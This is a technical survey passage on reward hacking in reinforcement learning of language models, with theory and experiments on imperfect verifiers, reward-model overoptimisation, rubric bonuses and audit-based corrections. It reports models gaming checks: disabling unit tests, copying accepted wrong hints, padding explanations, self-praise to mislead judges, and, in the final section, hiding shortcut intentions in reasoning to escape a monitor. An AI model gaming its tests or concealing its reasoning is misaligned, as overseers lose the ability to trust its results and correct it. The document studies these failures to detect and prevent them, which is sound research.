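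Rad and colleagues also describe an update that does follow the tilting path. Each step maximises reward minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the current policy, which keeps the ratio between responses with equal reward fixed. They call it GRPO with KL regularisation, but the usual penalty measures divergence from a fixed reference policy. With a fixed reference, gradient flow in the one-logit case can stop only at the tilted policy, where the error share is again 67%. Before it stops, the share can be well above 67%.

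### Hack bias and leakage

In a real network the groups share parameters. Let $s_C$, $s_E$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the groups' log-probabilities, so that each points in the direction that raises its group fastest. Moya and colleagues split the growth of the error share into two terms:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_E}{p_C}=p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_E-s_C)\cdot(s_C-s_N)}_{\text{correctness-to-hack leakage}}+\underbrace{q\,\lVert s_E-s_C\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

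Hack bias is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so for given gradients it grows as they become more common. Leakage is positive if the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. With one logit per group, leakage is always −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the threshold for $q$ is one half.

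Leakage depends on the rejected responses. Moya and colleagues tested this in a contextual bandit with eight prompts, 16 responses per group and four features per response. One feature separated correct responses from accepted errors. In every run, acceptance started at 67% and the error share at 30%, which made the initial hack bias 1.2. When the rejected responses resembled correct ones on that feature, leakage started at +1, because moving away from rejected responses also meant moving away from correct ones. Correctness rose briefly and then fell. When the rejected responses resembled the accepted errors, leakage started at −3 and correctness rose throughout. In an intermediate case, leakage started at −1, and correctness rose for a while before falling.

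In that intermediate case, the result also depended on the initial share of errors among accepted responses. Correctness rose throughout if that share started at 10% and fell throughout if it started at 50%. A small neural network showed the same three patterns.

### Random verifier errors

Another line of theory reaches more optimistic conclusions about imperfect verifiers because it assumes that their errors are random. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the verifier accepts any wrong response with probability $\rho_0$ and rejects any correct one with probability $\rho_1$, regardless of its text. This verifier, like the noisy one discussed earlier, is equivalent to the true reward if the error rates sum to less than 1. The gap between the mean scores of correct and wrong answers shrinks to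 $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$.

In Rad and colleagues' theoretical model of GRPO, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks during training if the verifier's error rates, $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$, add up to less than 1. It stays the same if they add up to exactly 1 and grows if they add up to more. Rad and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for 1,410 steps with simulated verifier errors. It solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training and 20.8% after training with a perfect verifier. After training with errors, it solved 18.6% with $\rho_0=0.2$ and $\rho_1=0.1$, 13.4% with both rates at 0.5, and 0.16% with $\rho_0=0.6$ and $\rho_1=0.5$.

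False acceptances did more harm than false rejections. A verifier that rejected 70% of correct answers and made no other errors gave 16.0%, while one that accepted 70% of wrong answers gave 14.6%. Rad and colleagues connect this with their result on late training, where the error rate shrinks as $1/t^2$ without false rejections and only as $1/t$ with them. But that result implies that the verifier with false acceptances should do better, and it did worse. Their equation does explain the finding when applied at low accuracy. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. For a prompt that the model solves 13% of the time, scores from the verifier with false acceptances have a standard deviation 2.3 times as large as scores from the other verifier, so the updates are smaller by the same factor.

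Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for what they describe as a biased gradient. One replaces the score with $(\tilde R-\rho_0)/(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$. The other needs only $\rho_1$, and weights accepted responses by $\rho_1$ and rejected ones by $\rho_1-1$. In their model, however, the noise only shortens the average gradient without changing its direction. The corrections don't change its direction either, since each one only rescales the noisy score or shifts it by a constant. Both still helped a lot in a test with simulated errors that depended on the format of the answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3% on six maths benchmarks before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training and about 31% with either correction. The gain probably comes from how the corrections change GRPO, for example by bypassing its normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them.

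### When errors depend on the text

Rad and colleagues suggest that the sign of $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ still gives the direction of learning when the error rates drift during training. Under exact tilting on one prompt this is true for errors of any kind. The slope of accuracy is the covariance of the true and proxy rewards, which equals

$$p_C(1-p_C)(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$$

if $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the error rates on the current policy's responses.

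Under ordinary gradients, a positive $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ does not guarantee that correctness rises when the verifier always accepts some wrong answers and always rejects others. In the one-logit example, $\rho_1$ is zero and $\rho_0$ starts at 0.5, reaches 0.75 when correctness peaks at 23%, and then climbs towards 1 without reaching it. So $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ stays positive throughout, even as correctness falls from its peak towards zero.

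*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on decimal arithmetic. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. A rule that rejected correct answers in a certain format also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid the format. Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off early but did not collapse, because a model can add the word and still solve the problem correctly. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models began to write code and make up its output. Collapse could occur even when the initial rate of false acceptances was very low. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), finds the same difference between random and systematic errors across the literature, but adds that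 random errors also lower the final result under a fixed training budget and a KL penalty.

### When the right answer is riskier

So far, correct answers and accepted errors have earned the same reward. A verifier can also give errors a higher average reward if the right behaviour sometimes fails. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a model that must say whether a program is correct. Tests can't prove correctness, so the verdict "correct" always earns $b$, even on a buggy program. The verdict "buggy" earns $r$ if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, and nothing otherwise. If the model finds such an input with probability $s$, the honest verdict on a buggy program earns $sr$ on average, so one would naturally expect training to preserve honesty if $sr>b$.

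Shared parameters complicate this. "Correct" is the right verdict on programs that work, and training on those programs makes it more likely on buggy ones too, much like leakage. Under simplifying assumptions about how the gradients on different programs interact, Bottman and Oblomkov prove that a GRPO step makes the model more honest exactly when

$$\frac{\tilde s\,r}{b}>1+\kappa.$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from the working programs. $\kappa$ shrinks as the model comes to give nearly always the same verdict on the working programs. Runs slightly above the threshold therefore drift towards bluffing before they recover. On code, honesty dropped almost to zero before the recovery.

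The success rate also changes during training. Bottman and Oblomkov used logic problems, where the model says whether a goal follows from given facts and rules, to compare a real checker with a lottery. The lottery rewarded the honest verdict at random, at the model's initial success rate, so both rewards had the same average under the starting policy. With $sr/b=0.95$ at the start, all four runs with the checker lost honesty and regained it, ending at 68–85%, while honesty collapsed in all four lottery runs. The checker rewards only valid attempts, so the attempts improved until they earned more reward than bluffing. This has to happen before bluffs replace the attempts, because a group of samples that all give the same verdict doesn't push the model towards either verdict. On harder problems, with $sr/b=0.92$, no run with the checker recovered within 160 steps.

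Increasing the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. At $sr/b=3$, two code models called only 45% and 52% of working programs correct. It worked better to train with a high reward for honesty until the success rate rose, and then lower the reward. On the harder problems, this kept three runs at least 67% honest with the ratio at 0.92, while runs trained at that ratio from the start ended at 47% or less. On the easier problems, a linear probe fitted to the model's activations before training could still recover the true answer after honesty had collapsed, so the model had not lost the information.

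### What the training record can reveal

Moya and colleagues prove three negative results about detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepted from the training record alone. The results hold even if the record includes every prompt, response, verifier label, probability and gradient. All three rest on the fact that training uses the verifier's labels, not whether the responses are actually correct. If different accepted responses were the correct ones, the run would be exactly the same.

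A monitor that looks for accepted errors therefore raises an alarm just as often when every accepted response is correct as when some are wrong. Even if we know that some are wrong, we can't tell which ones. Swapping the labels "correct" and "error" on all accepted responses leaves the record unchanged, so any guess about a given response has at least a 50% chance of being wrong under one of the two labellings. We also can't guarantee that an adjustment will make errors rarer, because one that does so under one labelling makes correct answers rarer under the other.

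These are worst-case results over every labelling that fits the verifier. They don't apply to a monitor that knows enough to exclude most of those labellings, as anyone who knows arithmetic can for a set of sums. They do apply to reward curves, gradient norms and KL penalties. Moya and colleagues show that with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training from the reference policy can change the probability of accepted errors by at most $\sqrt{(1-p_0)/(2\beta)}$, where $p_0$ is the initial acceptance rate. If that rate is 60%, the bound is at least 1, and so rules nothing out, unless $\beta$ is above 0.2. At any $\beta$, it doesn't show whether errors become more or less common.

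### Correcting training with audits

Audits supply the missing information by revealing whether an accepted response is correct. The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of the gradient of $p_E$ from each update. If every response is audited and the multiple is 1, this is the same as training on correctness, because $\nabla p-\nabla p_E=\nabla p_C$.

Moya and colleagues first remove the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient. What remains has no immediate effect on acceptance, so any probability that it takes from errors must go to correct answers. If $P_\perp$ denotes this projection, training follows

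$$\dot\theta=\nabla p-\lambda P_\perp\nabla p_E.$$

The probability of errors falls and correctness rises when

$$\lambda\,\lVert P_\perp\nabla p_E\rVert^2>\nabla p_E\cdot\nabla p.$$

At the start of the one-logit example, errors fall only if $\lambda$ is above about 2.05. Without the correction, correctness rises at a rate of 0.019 and errors rise at 0.070. With $\lambda=3$, correctness rises at 0.122 and errors fall at 0.032. Acceptance grows at the same rate in both cases.

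The guarantee needs strong assumptions. It covers exact gradient flow, without sampling noise, finite steps or an optimiser such as Adam. The verifier must never reject a correct answer. Otherwise the policy could lose the answers it wrongly rejects, and total correctness could fall even as errors become rarer. The audits must also cover every accepted error that the policy might write, which no real set of audits does, because a language model gives almost every string some probability. Partial audits still help if the gradients from the audited errors point in roughly the same direction as those from the rest, and random audits give an estimate of the full gradient that is right on average. The guarantee limits the error share over a whole run only if the correction stays strong enough throughout.

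In the bandit with a neural policy and full audits, the projected correction made errors rarer and correct answers more common. Without the projection, errors and correct answers both became rarer at first.

### A small language model with a planted hint

Moya and colleagues tested the theory with sampled gradients and ordinary optimiser steps. They trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. The verifier checked only the last two of the 12 digits in the answer. Every prompt contained a hint with a correct last pair and at least one mistake in the other digits, so the verifier accepted a copied hint even though it was wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they had used supervised training on correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers.

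These are the average results on test prompts after 20 rounds of GRPO.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Correctness fell in all five GRPO runs. The quarter audits needed only 72 labels per run on average. The projection helped early in training but made little difference by the end, when the unprojected correction reached 98.4% correctness with full audits and 96.1% with quarter audits. After five rounds with full audits, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

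Accuracy collapsed further under GRPO than the one-logit model predicts. With the same starting probabilities, that model predicts that about 27% of answers would still be correct when the verifier accepts 99.4% of them. Shared parameters may explain the difference, since copying a hint is a single behavior that earns reward on every prompt.

Because of that habit, the experiment is also weak evidence about how often reward hacking arises in ordinary training. Moya and colleagues put a wrong answer that the verifier accepts in every prompt and taught the model to copy it, so accepted errors outnumbered correct answers before reinforcement learning began. The run with a second mixture of demonstrations also started with more accepted errors (49%) than correct answers (31%). Neither run started with more correct answers than accepted errors, the case in which the one-logit model predicts that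 training would make errors rarer. For a model this small, the real task may also be much harder to learn than copying, which need not be true of a stronger model.

Verifier errors that nobody planted can behave quite differently. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports training three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO on basic Python problems. One set of runs used the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and another used about a hundred extra tests instead. Some wrong programs passed the original tests and earned reward, and an audit for one model confirmed that about half of the suspected errors were real bugs. But the share of reward going to suspected errors never grew over 400 steps. For the main model, the two sets of runs ended 0.2 percentage points apart on new problems. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different,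 so there was no single accepted error for training to concentrate on.

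## What experiments and training records show

Testing a prediction about reward hacking requires measuring the true reward, which nobody can compute for most real tasks. Some studies use a stronger model's score instead, and others choose a task simple enough to score exactly. The stronger model's score can't reveal mistakes that it shares with the proxy reward, so studies that rely on it may miss some hacking.

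### Rise and fall under a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurements of true reward rising and then falling. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, to stand in for the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO. With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell.

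Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and shift the gold score so that it starts at 0. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with different constants for each method. By these formulas, best-of-n loses all its gains at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score held up for longer.

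The early part of the best-of-n curve agrees with the theory of tilting. On one prompt, a weak tilt of strength $\lambda$ raises the true return by about $\lambda$ times the covariance of the two rewards, at a KL divergence of about $\lambda^2/2$ times the variance of the proxy. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives a gain of $\sqrt2\,r\,\sigma_R\,d$, where $r$ is the correlation between the rewards and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. (For best-of-n, the logarithm of a response's percentile replaces its proxy score.) So $\alpha$ roughly measures how well the proxy agrees with the gold model on ordinary responses, and $\beta$ measures how quickly that agreement weakens. As Gao and colleagues note, the reinforcement learning curve can't hold near the start because its slope there is infinite.

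Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence of best-of-n from the usual formula, $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is nearly exact when every response has a probability far below $1/n$, as is usual for long text. For their largest experiment, with $n=60{,}000$, it gives 10.0 nats. They chose their best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so the later data tested the curve's predictions.

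The exact shape of the curve matters less than the fitted formulas suggest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to results from methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but about the same error as a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n form. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

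Their experiment does test one of the theory's assumptions. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the gold score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, the average gold score must rise steadily with the proxy score. It didn't, so that description of the error is wrong. Heavy tails could explain the fall, but later measurements mostly found light upper tails on ordinary responses, so an error that depends on quality is more likely. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

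Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so the penalty acted like early stopping. This is compatible with the theory, under which the KL-penalised optimum has the highest *proxy* return for its divergence but not necessarily the highest true return. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings, and the KL penalty did help in the later comparison with chi-squared penalties.

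KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n, both in raising the gold score and in later lowering it. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. As in the example with four responses, the true return depends on the path as well as on the proxy return.

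The gold model can't show whether people would have liked the responses, and Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. The labels also have a smaller problem. The response with the higher gold score always won, and comparisons without noise reveal only the order of responses, not the gaps between their scores. Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxies' scores afterwards, but one scale factor can't correct gaps that are wrong by different amounts. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so this problem could have affected only the reinforcement learning results.

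### Rise and fall without training

Khalaf and colleagues say that the true return inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of sampling methods, but their theorem also allows it to only rise or only fall. Their experiments fit the theorem better than they fit the claim of inevitability.

One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, generated by a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The proxy was designed to equal the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. If this bad region is the top 5%, best-of-n picks from it with probability $1-0.95^n$, which is 40% at $n=10$ and 92% at $n=50$. From about $n=50$, a well-tuned soft version of best-of-n scored about 10% higher than the ordinary version. This confirms that the tuning method works when the proxy fails at the top, but it can't show that real proxies fail there.

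In the other experiment, Khalaf and colleagues treated AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons, in some cases adding noise to a quarter of the labels, and then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell, while in others the proxy disagreed with it from the start and the best policy was the reference policy. So the rise and fall is common in small reward models, but a developer can't assume the true reward will rise at first.

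Khalaf and colleagues also introduce a variant called best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random. At the same proxy return, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the exponentially tilted policy's, so experimenters can study tilting without training a model for each $\beta$. This result assumes that proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Developers can achieve that by converting scores to percentiles, but the conversion changes the tilted policy because tilting depends on the gaps between scores. Best-of-Poisson therefore approximates a KL-penalised policy trained on percentiles, and does not show how extreme raw scores would affect a policy trained on them.

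### Verifiers that check only the answer

When the reward comes from a verifier, experimenters can often compute exactly whether an answer is correct. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) use logic puzzles in which a model sees trains labelled eastbound or westbound and must write a rule that explains the labels. The verifier checks only that the answer gives each train the right label, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains. To detect such lists, the researchers rename all the trains and check the same answer again. A real rule still passes, but a list fails because it depends on the old names.

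Helff and colleagues tested this on 1,000 puzzles per model. GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed only the weaker check, and the small GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Over 90% of all such answers came from the harder half of the puzzles. Models that they believe had no training on verifiable rewards gave none, and they conclude that the behaviour is specific to such training. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because two Olmo models that did have this training also gave none, and they only presume that OpenAI's models had it.

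A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one on the weak check and one on the strict check, which uses renamed trains. In the weak-check run, both scores rose together until about step 250. The weak score then kept climbing while the strict score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the strict-check run, the gap stayed near zero.

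This run is not an example of hacking under the strict definition of a hackable pair, because the true return stopped rising but didn't fall. In Moya and colleagues' terms, the share of errors among accepted answers grew just fast enough to cancel the gain from higher acceptance. Their simplest model, which has one logit per group, predicts that accepted errors become rarer if they start out less common than correct answers. In this run, they started out rare but became common. Shared parameters could explain this, since listing the trains is one habit that works on every puzzle. But the simple model could also be right for each puzzle separately, because on a hard puzzle a list may be more likely than a correct rule from the beginning.

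The true reward did fall in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The task is an arithmetic puzzle presented as two code files, one for the solution and one for the test. The proxy reward is whether the test passes. A model can pass by solving the puzzle, or by tampering with the test or the problem. The true reward checks the arithmetic against the original problem, and the model never trains on this reward.

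The theory assumes a fixed reward, and this case meets that assumption even though the model tampers with the grader. The model submits everything in a single response, and a fixed procedure turns that response into a 0 or a 1. The theorems therefore apply to a response that disables the test as they do to any other incorrect response the procedure accepts.

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO on a proxy that all of them could have hacked, but only two learned to exploit it. The rest got better at the puzzle. In another set of runs, they first fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at first, but several learned to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating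 on 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1-8B, after the same fine-tuning, hardly cheated at all.

Exact tilting can't produce this, because it keeps the ratio of cheats to honest solutions fixed on each prompt. Cheats could come to dominate only where they already outnumbered honest solutions. The form of the cheating suggests that shared parameters are responsible. Nearly every cheat by the Qwen model disabled the test in the same way, which resembles the behavior of the small model that Moya and colleagues had taught to copy hints. In Zhang's study of leaky test suites, the wrong programs were all different, and errors never took over.

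Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples while keeping the total number of examples at 2,000. With 5% cheating examples, three smaller models started cheating later than with 10% or 20%, and two of the three also settled at a lower rate of cheating. When they removed all the cheating examples from the original data, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy. The verifier was the same throughout, so the difference came from the starting policy.

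They also gave cheats a reward of $1-p$, with the penalty $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. In theory, any positive penalty makes honest solutions the only optimum, although the proxy remains hackable because a cheat still gets a higher reward than a failure. All three penalties cut cheating to below 20%, and larger penalties cut it further. So training differed noticeably between rewards with the same optimal policies, as one would expect when a run stops before reaching the optimum.

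The behavior also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the share of the same Qwen model's passing solutions that exploited the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. A smaller language model judged which solutions did so, and its agreement with people was only moderate to good. The tree model does not cover this kind of spread, because it lets a policy's response to each prompt be set separately, so training on some prompts need not change responses to others.

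### An exact check on the reasons

The verifiers in those experiments judged answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can also check the reasons exactly. A model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that mattered. Requests have ten features, and only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out every minimal set of features that settles each decision. The true reward balances how many of the cited features are relevant and how many of the needed features the model cites.

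Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on this reward and on several flawed versions of it. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the table has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True reward afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule missing from its copy of the policy | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model extracts the cited features | 0.865 |
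| Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The verifiers in the last two rows can't detect padding, and the models learned to pad. In one run with the last verifier, the proxy reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. A typical explanation late in training cited eight features when three were enough. This is the clearest case here of training passing through two policies that make a proxy hackable in the strict sense, and it doesn't depend on a stand-in.

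The harmless verifier with a missing rule gave the trained models scores of only 0.46 to 0.62, when their true scores were above 0.8. By Theorem 1 this proxy is surely hackable, since it is far from a rescaled copy of the true score. But it usually ranks two explanations correctly, and training on it did as well as training on the true score. This supports the earlier argument that a proxy that ranks outputs correctly but gets the gaps between their scores wrong can be hackable without plain gradient ascent ever hacking it.

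The result that random verifier errors only rescale the reward applies to errors in a final verdict of right or wrong. In this experiment, random misreading introduces errors before the reward is computed, and the reward formula is not linear in the features, so averaging over the errors doesn't give a rescaled copy of the true reward. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the result, because the assumption of simple random noise doesn't apply here.

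The verifier that checks only the decision soon accepted everything. In 137 of 150 steps, all the responses in a group had the same score, so GRPO-style normalisation produced no learning signal. The strict definition does not take such ties into account. The true reward fell during this run, but by less than the measurement error.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The decision-only verifier did so 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, and the verifier in the last row did so 21% of the time. This error rate predicted which kind of failure each run would show when combined with how often the verifier's scores tied and whether they were too high or too low on average. It is more useful than hackability, but measuring it requires knowing which explanation is actually better.

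The size of the effect did not replicate. In ten further runs with different software and settings, models trained on the last verifier ended 0.02 to 0.10 below models trained on the exact one, compared with 0.22 originally. This gap includes both harm and missed improvement. Only about 0.08 of the original 0.22 was a fall from the starting point, so the smaller gaps in the later runs may reflect slower learning without any fall in true reward.

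### Rubrics with an added or missing term

A rubric reward is a weighted sum of criteria, so the theory predicts that a policy will sacrifice criteria that matter for ones that raise the reward more. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the simplest case, in which the sum includes one irrelevant term. A language model judged responses against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise of itself. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets with four bonuses each. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to get the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

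The tilting formula explains much of this pattern. Let $b$ be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 otherwise, $q$ the share of responses that have it, $\alpha$ the bonus (unrelated to the constant in the curves above), and $\Delta$ the average rubric score of responses with the feature minus that of responses without it. For the proxy $R+\alpha b$ on one prompt,

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\alpha+\Delta,\qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathrm{Var}(R)+\alpha\,q(1-q)\,\Delta.$$

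The feature spreads whenever the bonus exceeds the loss in quality the feature causes. The rubric score falls only if the feature reduces quality and the remaining variation in quality is small. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\Delta=-0.2$ and the feature in half of all responses, the standard deviation of $R$ must be below 0.16 for the score to fall. Early in training the feature is rare and quality varies a lot, so the score rises, but it can fall later.

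The formula also predicts that the more a feature is associated with good responses, the sooner it will spread, and Wang and colleagues found this pattern. On the health dataset, kind wishes were about as common in good responses as in bad ones, and the model was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, and the model didn't exploit it until step 460. The predicted order held on both datasets, but there were only six runs in total.

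In a setting that Wang and colleagues examined closely, the feature's share took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whatever the size of the bonus, although a larger bonus should make the feature spread faster. They suggest that this feature, a strict format, was hard for the model to produce. When asked directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time. GRPO's normalisation may also contribute, because once the bonus accounts for most of the differences in reward within a group, changing its size hardly changes the normalised scores.

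This experiment shows exactly when a model starts to exploit a known flaw, but it measures true quality with the same kind of judge, without the bonus. Outside benchmarks give slightly different results. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. With the other two bonuses that it learned to exploit, it still improved a little over its score before training, so a model can exploit a rubric and still get better at the task.

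Models can also learn to praise themselves when no one has planted a bonus for it. Early in the experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model learned to write that it had followed all the instructions, which misled the judge. The researchers gave the judge two more criteria for detecting such tricks, in effect adding weight to a missing term, and they report that this solved the problem. The model also received the reward only if its response met every criterion, so it couldn't make up for one failure by doing well elsewhere.

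Missing terms are harder to test because no one knows the full list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* approaches this by separating gaps in the rubric from errors in applying it. Researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They had three frontier models check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. In medicine, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

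A better judge can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. After weighting, the gain added about 13 percentage points to the rubric score and the loss subtracted only about 0.2. Frontier models judging without the rubric rated the responses as more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

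Replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one removed about three-fifths of the decline in overall quality in medicine and four-fifths in science. The remaining decline is a rough upper limit on the damage from missing criteria, because the stronger judge's own mistakes could account for part of it. The researchers did not change the rubrics and train again, so the link to missing criteria is a correlation. They also ran each configuration only once.

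The choice of stand-in also affects whether training appears to have improved the model. The medical model trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by doctors. But frontier models judging without a rubric rated it worse after the same training. One of these measures must be missing something that matters, and neither experiment shows which.

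Both rubric studies also looked for warning signs that developers could use. The Scale AI researchers sampled responses with the rubric in the model's prompt, then measured how much less likely those responses were without the rubric. This gap shrank as the model improved, and stopped shrinking at about the point where the frontier judges' scores stopped rising. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the logged prompts, responses, scores and rubrics, and it usually located the start of hacking to within a few dozen training steps. All six runs in that comparison contained hacking, so it could not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

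These successes are consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues that a training record alone can't reveal accepted errors, because a language model that can read a rubric or recognise empty self-praise uses knowledge from outside that record. That knowledge could still fail to catch errors that look like good answers.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Written reasoning is part of the response, so a reward on finished text can depend on it. Suppose developers want to discourage shortcuts but penalise responses whose reasoning mentions one. If two responses take the same shortcut and give the same answer, but only one mentions the shortcut, the other gets a higher reward. The true reward depends on whether the model took a shortcut, but the proxy depends on whether the reasoning mentions one, so the two rewards are an ordinary hackable pair.

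Suppose that, of 1,000 responses to one prompt, 90 take a shortcut openly and 10 take one silently. If exact tilting cuts the open ones to 30, the freed probability goes to all other responses in proportion to their original probabilities, so the silent ones rise only from 10 to about 11. Their share of all shortcuts still rises from 10% to 26%, mostly because there are fewer open ones. A rising share of silent shortcuts therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to hide them.

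If the silent ones rose to 40 instead, training must have moved the model specifically towards silent shortcuts. This is plausible in a network with shared parameters, because an open and a silent shortcut differ by only a few sentences. Someone counting only open shortcuts would then see a fall of two-thirds, while the total would have fallen by 30%, from 100 to 70.

Such a penalty would also make reading the model's reasoning a less reliable way to measure the true reward. In this second case, a reader would find 90% of the shortcuts before the penalty and 43% afterwards.

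Khalifa and colleagues describe how coding agents in earlier work by Baker and colleagues (2025) first exploited their tests openly. Under more optimisation pressure, the agents hid their intention in their reasoning but kept exploiting the tests at a high rate.
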